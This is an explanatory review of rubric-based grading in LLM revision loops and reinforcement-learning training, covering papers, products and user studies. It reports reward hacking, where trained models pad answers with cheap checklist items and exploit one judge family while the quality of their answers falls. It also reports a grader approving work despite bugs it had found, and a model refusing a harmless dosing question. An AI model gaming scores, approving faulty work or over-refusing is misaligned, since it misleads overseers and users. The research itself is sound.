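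A reviser can fix a false date and some padding without ranking them. It needs weights for the criteria when there is room for only one of two facts, and the revision loop needs them to choose between drafts.

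## Experiments that train models on one score or many

Developers also use evaluations to train models. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO compare a group of answers to the same prompt and make the model more likely to write answers like those that score above the group's average. If four answers score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.55, so training encourages the last answer, which is 0.25 above it, and discourages the first, which is 0.15 below. Because training requires one number per answer, a system that scores answers with a rubric must first combine its results for the separate criteria. The model never receives a written critique.

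These experiments are relevant to revision because training applies the same evaluations to far more answers. Self-Refine rewrites a draft up to four times, while a training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) scores 153,600 answers (8 for each of 64 prompts at each of 300 steps). If padding raises the score, each padded answer makes the model more likely to pad again. Training can therefore change how a model writes because of a weakness in the evaluation that might rarely affect revision.

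### The same judge with and without criteria

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of the two formats in training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for science, medicine, instruction following and creative writing, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge throughout. In the single-score condition, the judge received the training goal, the prompt, the answer and, where one existed, a reference answer. In the rubric conditions, it gave a yes-or-no verdict and a brief reason for each criterion, and the score was the total weight of the criteria met.

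| Test | No training | Single score with reference | Starting rubric, frozen | Final rubric, frozen | Rubric updated during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 35.0 | 39.2 | 38.9 | 40.9 | 41.2 |
| HealthBench | 22.7 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.3 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| InfoBench (instructions) | 78.1 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 28.2 | 34.3 | 35.2 | 36.1 | 36.3 |
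| WritingBench | 45.2 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 37.4 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

The model trained with the single score did worse than the one trained with the updated rubric on all seven tests, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. When Wu and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen3-4B, the gap was 0.4 to 4.1 points.

Most of this gap comes from the content of the criteria rather than from scoring them separately. The starting rubric, which the judge also scored criterion by criterion, beat the single score by only 0.4 points on average and scored lower on GPQA-Diamond. Repeated tests of the same trained model had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points, so a lead of 0.4 could easily be chance. Using the final rubric from the start added another 1.5 points, and updating the rubric during training added 0.2 more.

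Language models update the rubric after looking for signs that the model in training is gaining points without improving and consulting records of earlier steps. In one example, a user asks whether to double the next dose of amoxicillin after missing one. The model in training refuses to answer and sends the user to a doctor or pharmacist. It earned points for avoiding dosing changes, recommending a professional and sounding cautious. The records showed that an earlier penalty for refusing had led to overly direct answers about risky doses, so the language models changed the rubric to penalise refusals only for harmless questions and added points for standard guidance. After the update, the model in training tells the user not to double the dose.

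The single-score judge's instructions did not include these corrections. A fairer test would add them and still have the judge return one number.

### One grade after reading the rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models using a separate rubric for each prompt. In one version, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion and the system calculated a weighted sum. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one grade from 1 to 10. The single grade produced the best results overall in medicine and science. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as potentially brittle, though easier to inspect. They set theirs by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

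Criteria also helped in the single-grade version, where the judge gave one overall score. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training, a model scored 23.9% when the judge that graded it in training saw neither a rubric nor a reference answer. Models scored 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer, 34.8% when it saw a rubric written by physicians, and 35.9% when it saw a rubric that a language model had derived from a reference answer. A rubric written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, about the same as the reference answer itself.

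The judge returned one number in all of these conditions, so the gains came from what the judge had read. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. But the single-grade version also beat plain grades on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, by up to 7% (relative). A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for individual prompts.

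### Accurate verdicts and useful ones

Zhang and colleagues, whose revision test hid the rubric from the writer, also compared judge settings for training. They trained two small models with each of two judges and tested the results on four sets of questions, giving 16 comparisons per setting. They measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models, so it reflects agreement with other models, not with people.

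Models trained on ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion outperformed models trained on yes-or-no verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, they did better in seven of eight, although that judge was less accurate when giving ratings than verdicts in all four settings the researchers examined.

Suppose one summary of the Ebola article covers four of the five key facts and another covers only one. A yes-or-no judge correctly fails both on completeness, so they get the same score and the difference between them has no effect on training. A judge that gives them 7 and 3 might be wrong about the exact numbers, but it puts them in the right order. Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight settings. Rubric Response Theory also tries to break ties, but without changing the verdicts.

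Judging all the criteria in one call saves money, but it led to a better model in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced more ties. It also made the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more lenient, especially towards criteria in the first part of the rubric.

The order of the judge's output also mattered. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best or joint-best model in 12 of 16 cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. That can't be the whole explanation, because verdicts without a critique also avoid this problem, but they were best in only three cases. Many of the differences in these comparisons are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the counts are more informative than any single result.

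A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. *RAR²* (2026), from Tencent and three universities, has the judge assess 16 answers to a prompt on each criterion more than once. Verdicts on a criterion can vary because the answers differ or because the judge is inconsistent. The share of variation that reflects real differences, after averaging K verdicts, follows the formula for the reliability of a test with K items. The correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer replaces the correlation between items. If that correlation is 0.2, the share is 20% for a single verdict and 56% for an average of five. The method normally keeps a criterion only if this share is sufficiently likely to be at least half. Compared with averaging the verdicts on every criterion, this filtering raised average scores on five test sets by 3.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.7 points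 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

Unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. Making the judge always choose its most likely next word made its verdicts steadier but lowered their agreement with experts by more than 15%.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, scoring each answer by a weighted sum of verdicts on a checklist of up to 60 criteria. They then tested the model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training checklists. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on for many conversations, such as stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The model did not train on these criteria.

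The table gives averages over three training runs. The main judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the judge that supplied the training scores, and GPT-5.6 Luna belongs to neither family.

| Training score | Coverage (DeepSeek) | Appropriateness (DeepSeek) | Appropriateness (Doubao) | Appropriateness (GPT-5.6) | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 33.7 | 3,000 |
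| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 69.8 | 14.4 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 73.9 | 22.4 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 | 77.8 | 21.6 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 75.9 | 20.3 | 9,800 |

With DeepSeek as judge, training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Appropriateness fell under all three judges, but by different amounts. With Doubao-lite as judge, it fell by only 8.2 points, while coverage rose by 17.7. The share of appropriateness criteria on which Doubao-lite passed an answer and DeepSeek failed it rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward. The model had apparently learned to score well with one family of judges in particular.

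DeepSeek's verdicts agreed with physicians' almost as well as physicians' verdicts agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The decline also appeared when judges compared answers without seeing any rubric. DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 94%.

### Cheap points and costly ones

A weighted sum lets a model make up for failing hard criteria by meeting easy ones. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, and it is much easier to produce. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both appropriateness criteria.

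The researchers checked this explanation without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the score changed on a 100-point scale. Mentioning an item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending a needless and risky test did not lower the score.

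The proposed fix, ProRubric, has a language model sort the checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In a medical emergency, the stages could be ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns the points assigned to a group only if it meets every criterion in that group, and it loses those points if it triggers the group's failure clause, such as "delays urgent care".

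If a score is the plain sum of eight independent, equally weighted criteria, raising the chance of meeting one by 10 percentage points always adds 0.0125 to the expected score. If the criteria are instead split into two groups of four, and a group counts only when all four are met, the same increase adds 0.006 when the other three criteria in the group each have a 50% chance of being met, and 0.036 when they each have a 90% chance. Grouping therefore rewards completing a nearly finished group much more than adding an isolated mention.

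ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. Several simpler remedies failed. Answers that were 42% shorter scored 27.1, so length alone wasn't the problem. Changing the weights, including tripling those of critical criteria, left the score at 25.3. A penalty for straying from the original model helped only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

In medicine, one overall grade did as well as ProRubric, using the original checklist without groups. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the overall grade scored 47.6 on appropriateness, compared with 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum. This agrees with what Gunjal and colleagues found. In science, where criteria often require an answer to derive a result rather than just mention it, the overall grade recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

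The problem also varies by subject. On a common set of criteria, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why appropriateness rose in writing.

### Missing criteria and mistaken judges

*Scoring Higher* attributes the decline to the way the system adds up verdicts, yet more than 60% of it remained after the researchers changed this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a similar reversal and attributed it to faults that the rubrics don't mention. The two explanations are compatible. The *Scoring Higher* researchers also added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric.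 Some of the improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria. Even with this criterion added, the untrained model still scored higher.

Training can also make a judge's mistakes more common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports how often three stronger judges all disagreed with the training judge about criteria that, according to the training judge, the model had just learned to satisfy. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%.

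The judge's errors fell into three groups of similar size: giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it only implied what was required, or when it made a related but different point. For example, the judge might credit a summary of the Ebola article with describing all three scientific steps when the summary mentions only the trials. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

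The scores GPT-4o-mini gave the model kept rising, but the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The researchers found a way to detect this without a stronger judge. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores.

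### Over-optimisation of single scores

Reward models have the same weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites many earlier studies in which training raised a reward model's score without a matching gain in quality, often by making answers longer. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *AMARIS*, training Qwen3-4B on a single score lowered its IFEval result from 80.9 to 79.3 without reference answers and to 79.2 with them, though most other results improved.

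None of these experiments trains one model on a conventional reward model and another on a rubric, then tests both on criteria that neither used, so they don't show which format deteriorates faster. The closest comparison is in the medical table, where training on one overall grade lowered appropriateness by 17.4 points and training on the weighted sum lowered it by 28.1. But the judge that gave the overall grade was given the rubric, unlike a conventional reward model.

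Rubrics make the problem easier to diagnose than a reward model's rising score does, because the score has no parts to inspect. With a rubric, someone can compare verdicts criterion by criterion, find the criteria whose wording the model satisfies without meeting their intent, and reword them. Shan and Shao interpret this kind of failure as overfitting to one version of the rubric, which is a good reason to update the rubric as *AMARIS* does.

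### Consequences for revision loops

The easy points are a risk for revision too, because the researchers measured them on answers from an untrained model. A loop that keeps any rewrite with a higher weighted sum could accept one that mentions an extra checklist item but drops the most important advice. One possible safeguard is to send the reviser the failed criteria but have the judge read the rubric and choose between drafts by one overall grade. Developers can also check finished drafts against a few criteria that the reviser never saw.

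The size of the collapse is much less likely to carry over to revision. In a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, during which the judge scored 25,600 answers. A reviser makes only a handful of attempts, and the underlying model doesn't change between them. A reviser can also read an instruction to put urgent advice first, whereas a model in training has to infer this from scores. Best-of-N selection applies more pressure as N grows, but even choosing among 40 answers applies far less than a full training run.

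The best judge settings may also differ between training and revision. Ratings help training mainly by separating answers that would otherwise tie, and they should help a revision loop choose between drafts for the same reason. Yes-or-no verdicts have an advantage for deciding what to repair that training can't use. In seven of the eight settings that Zhang and colleagues examined, the judge's critique supported a yes-or-no verdict more often than a rating.

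## Products and user studies that revise against written criteria

Developers no longer have to build a revision loop themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released a feature called Outcomes in public beta. In June LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, released a similar feature. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search. Both products give the writer verdicts on several criteria along with a critique.

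### Anthropic's Outcomes

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a loop in which a developer describes the work for an agent and writes a rubric for a grader. Once the agent finishes a draft, the grader checks each criterion independently and explains which passed or failed. It works in a separate context window, so the agent's reasoning can't influence it. The agent revises until every criterion passes or it reaches the limit on rounds, which is 3 by default and 20 at most. The loop also ends if the rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the developer's description.

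*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) publishes a complete run in which an agent writes a one-page brief on whether public fast chargers for electric cars make money in the United States. The task lists seven topics in a few words each, and the rubric defines what counts as covering them. For example, the task lists "named-operator economics", and the rubric requires a specific charging company's net profit or loss from its most recent annual or quarterly report, cited to the filing with the SEC, the US stock market regulator. The grader must also open every cited page, find the quotation word for word and check that it supports the claim.

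The first draft met five of the seven items. It missed the other two because it gave no number for demand charges, the fees that utilities charge for peak power use, and took the charging company EVgo's loss from a news article. The writer added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and cited a document on the SEC's website for the loss. The grader rejected the document because it was a press release that EVgo had filed there, not an annual or quarterly report. The writer then found the annual report for 2024, and the grader passed the brief. The run took just under 13 minutes.

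A score of "6 out of 7" alone probably wouldn't have led the writer to the right filing. But the writer hadn't been given the rubric, so part of the feedback's value was that it supplied requirements missing from the task, including the need for this kind of filing. In *RefineBench*, providing the checklist accounted for about two-thirds of the benefit of guided revision, so putting the rubric in the writer's prompt might have saved a round of revision here. Nowicki and Bhat agree that this helps a writer target the requirements, but they argue that a writer grading its own work won't recheck its quotations.

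### The reported gains

According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), agents in the company's tests succeeded up to 10 points more often with Outcomes than with "a standard prompting loop", and the hardest tasks benefited most. On internal benchmarks for generating files, task success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or a margin of error, and doesn't name a separate baseline for the file results.

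These figures suggest that the whole package works better than the baseline, but they can't show that the criteria are the reason. No group received one overall score for comparison. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attempts the baseline allowed, so extra attempts may explain some of the gain. The separate grader, the written explanations and the more detailed definition of success could each have helped.

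### LangChain's rubric middleware

Middleware is code that a developer adds around an agent. Seshadri and Runkle (2026), in *Introducing Rubrics*, describe a version that runs much the same loop as Outcomes. Each failed criterion comes with a "gap", a note on what to fix, as LangChain's *Grading rubrics* documents. The main differences concern the grader:

| | Anthropic's Outcomes | LangChain's middleware |
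|---|---|---|
| What the grader reads | The work, without the agent's reasoning | The transcript of the agent's work |
| Grader model | The same as the writer's | The developer's choice, often a cheaper one |
| Tools for checking | The same as the writer's | Whatever the developer provides |
| Default limit | 3 rounds | 3 rounds |

A grader that sees the transcript can check how the agent did the work as well as the result, but the agent's own account may sway the grader.

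Seshadri and Runkle illustrate the method with a function that finds duplicates in a list, but they report no success rates. When the grader ran the tests, the first version failed one because it crashed on a list that contained other lists. The grader reported the failure, and the second version passed every test. They recommend the method mainly for tasks with clear, verifiable criteria, such as passing tests, avoiding forbidden patterns or covering required sections.

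Anthropic also recommends Outcomes for subjective qualities, such as whether a text matches a brand's voice. The closest evidence comes from an engineer's account, published by Anthropic, of designing websites with a similar loop. A grader scored each design on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique. Scores improved over 5 to 15 rounds before levelling off, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Describing the best designs as "museum quality" in the criteria made the results look more alike. Even the first designs were noticeably better than those made without the criteria, so the criteria seem to have helped before the grader gave any feedback.

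### iRULER: people revising with three kinds of feedback

The study of the writing tool *iRULER* did include overall feedback, with people as the revisers. Its 48 participants were university students with strong English, who revised essays of about 200 words by learners of English. The essays started at around 60 out of 100. Each student used one of three kinds of feedback from GPT-4.1:

- Overall feedback: a score out of 100 and a comment of two or three sentences on the main strength and the most important weaknesses.
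- Criterion scores: a score from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, with descriptions of the levels and a weighted total, but no reasons.
- iRULER: the same scores, plus explanations of why the essay got one level and not another, and suggested edits for reaching a chosen level.

Students in the first two groups could ask a chatbot for edits. Everyone revised one essay without help, then two with their assigned feedback, then a last one without help. GPT-4.1 graded the essays both with an overall prompt and with the four-criterion rubric.

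| | Overall feedback | Criterion scores | iRULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained, overall grader | 16.1 | 19.2 | 26.7 |
| Points gained, rubric grader | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Rise in unaided improvement from first to last essay, rubric grader | 4.2 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Helpfulness, rated from −3 to 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

iRULER clearly beat overall feedback. Its lead over criterion scores was significant with the overall grader but not with the rubric grader. Students with criterion scores gained more than those with overall feedback, but the paper reports no significant difference in essay quality between these two groups. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the students who got separate scores lost the comment. The gap was 7.6 points with the rubric they had been revising to meet and only 3.1 with the overall grader.

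iRULER uses the same criteria as the criterion-scores condition but adds explanations and ready-made edits. These additions raised scores by about 7 points with either grader, though some of the increase may reflect GPT-4.1 grading edits that it had written to raise the rubric scores. The unaided essays avoid that problem, and the iRULER group improved most on those too. As a check on the graders, two English tutors who didn't know the conditions rated half of the essays. Their totals agreed better with the rubric grader (0.88, where 1 is perfect) than with the overall grader (0.76), but they used the same rubric as the rubric grader.

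Some students who got overall feedback were frustrated when their edits didn't change the score, and one wanted to give up. A student who got a score for each criterion found the rubric too general to act on. An iRULER user complained that the tool kept making the text longer without adding content.

In a second experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch and received the same three kinds of feedback on them. The finished rubrics scored 76.8 points from the overall grader when people had overall feedback, 77.4 with criterion scores and 83.1 with iRULER. Here people rated criterion scores without reasons as less helpful (1.1) than an overall score with a comment (1.7).

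Six more people completed the whole cycle of writing a rubric, revising a text with it and refining the rubric. Their texts' scores rose by 10.5 points on average, but the study had no comparison group, and the rubric could change between the first score and the last. One participant noticed that the organisation criterion was also prompting grammar edits, and decided to limit it to structure. Another found it exhausting to judge the rubric and the text at the same time.

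### Paying for verdicts and rubrics

Judging each criterion in its own call is more reliable than judging a whole checklist at once, according to *RubricEval* (2026), but slower and more expensive. Rao and Callison-Burch made 4.9 times as many requests when they judged criteria separately, but paid only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanations that the judge writes, and it has to write about every criterion either way. The difference in cost grows with the number of criteria. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, separate calls cost 1.3 times as much with two criteria per output and 2.5 times as much with ten.

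Writing a rubric can cost far more than using it. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a model writes a rubric for each programming task at a median cost of $0.25, while judging one submission against it costs $0.0052. Three rounds of judging would cost under 2 cents, and the rubric about 16 times as much unless it can be reused for other work. Human experts cost even more, and they spent 11 hours on each problem in Meta's benchmark.

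Both companies offer ways to reduce this work. Anthropic suggests showing Claude a good example and having it turn the example's strengths into criteria. LangChain's *Goals and rubrics* describes a coding agent that drafts criteria from a short objective and lets the user accept, edit or reject them before it starts.

The revisions can be the largest expense. In the Anthropic engineer's account, a system of planner, builder and grader cost over 20 times as much as a single agent to make a program for designing video games. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the other was playable. But the larger system also planned and built many more features, so grading accounts for only part of the extra cost. A later project, a music production program, took about 4 hours and $124. The engineer concluded that a grader is worth paying for when the model can't do a task reliably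 by itself. Fewer tasks met that condition with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5.

### When to stop

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out that a fixed limit on rounds wastes money on easy tasks and can cut off hard ones. It proposes turning each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stopping when consecutive embeddings are close together. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) finds that the changes shrink roughly exponentially from round to round, and also suggests stopping once they stay below a threshold.

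But a text can stop changing while it still has a serious fault. Replacing the press release with the annual report changed very little of the charging brief but satisfied the last criterion. A rule based only on the amount of change might have ended the revision one round earlier.

Stopping when every criterion passes bases the decision on quality, but each round gives a flawed draft another chance to pass. Suppose the writer never fixes a fault, and each new grader has a 20% chance of overlooking it. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three graders passes the draft is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Nowicki and Bhat prefer a grader that is too strict to one that is too lenient, because the strict one only adds a round of revision, while the lenient one leaves the bad version in place.

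Developers also have to handle drafts that never pass. When LangChain's loop reaches its limit, the application receives the last draft without any warning in the text, so *RubricMiddleware* tells developers to check a separate status field. Since the last draft isn't always the best, a careful developer would also save the earlier ones.

### Faults that a grader passes

Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders tend to approve everything by default. If the rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges, the grader can approve it after finding a paragraph on the subject. Requiring a dollar figure or a share of operating costs makes the grader look for evidence. The Anthropic engineer saw Claude find real bugs and then reason its way to approving the work anyway. The engineer corrected this over several rounds of comparing the grader's logs with their own judgement and rewriting its instructions.

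Even a careful rubric leaves out some requirements. The charging brief was supposed to fill one page, but after the first revision it had nearly 8,000 characters, enough for about two pages. The rubric had no item on length, so the grader did not flag the extra length. When developers train a model on rubrics with such gaps, the model can learn to exploit the gaps.

The approved brief also has two faults that the rubric did cover. The rubric requires the quoted passage to support the claim, but the quotation cited for EVgo's loss is only the heading of a financial table, with no loss figure. The rubric also asks for the most recent filing, and the grader accepted a report for 2024 in a run dated May 2026, by which time EVgo should have filed several newer ones. Adding a criterion would fix the length problem, but a developer would find these two errors only by checking the grader's verdicts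 against the sources.
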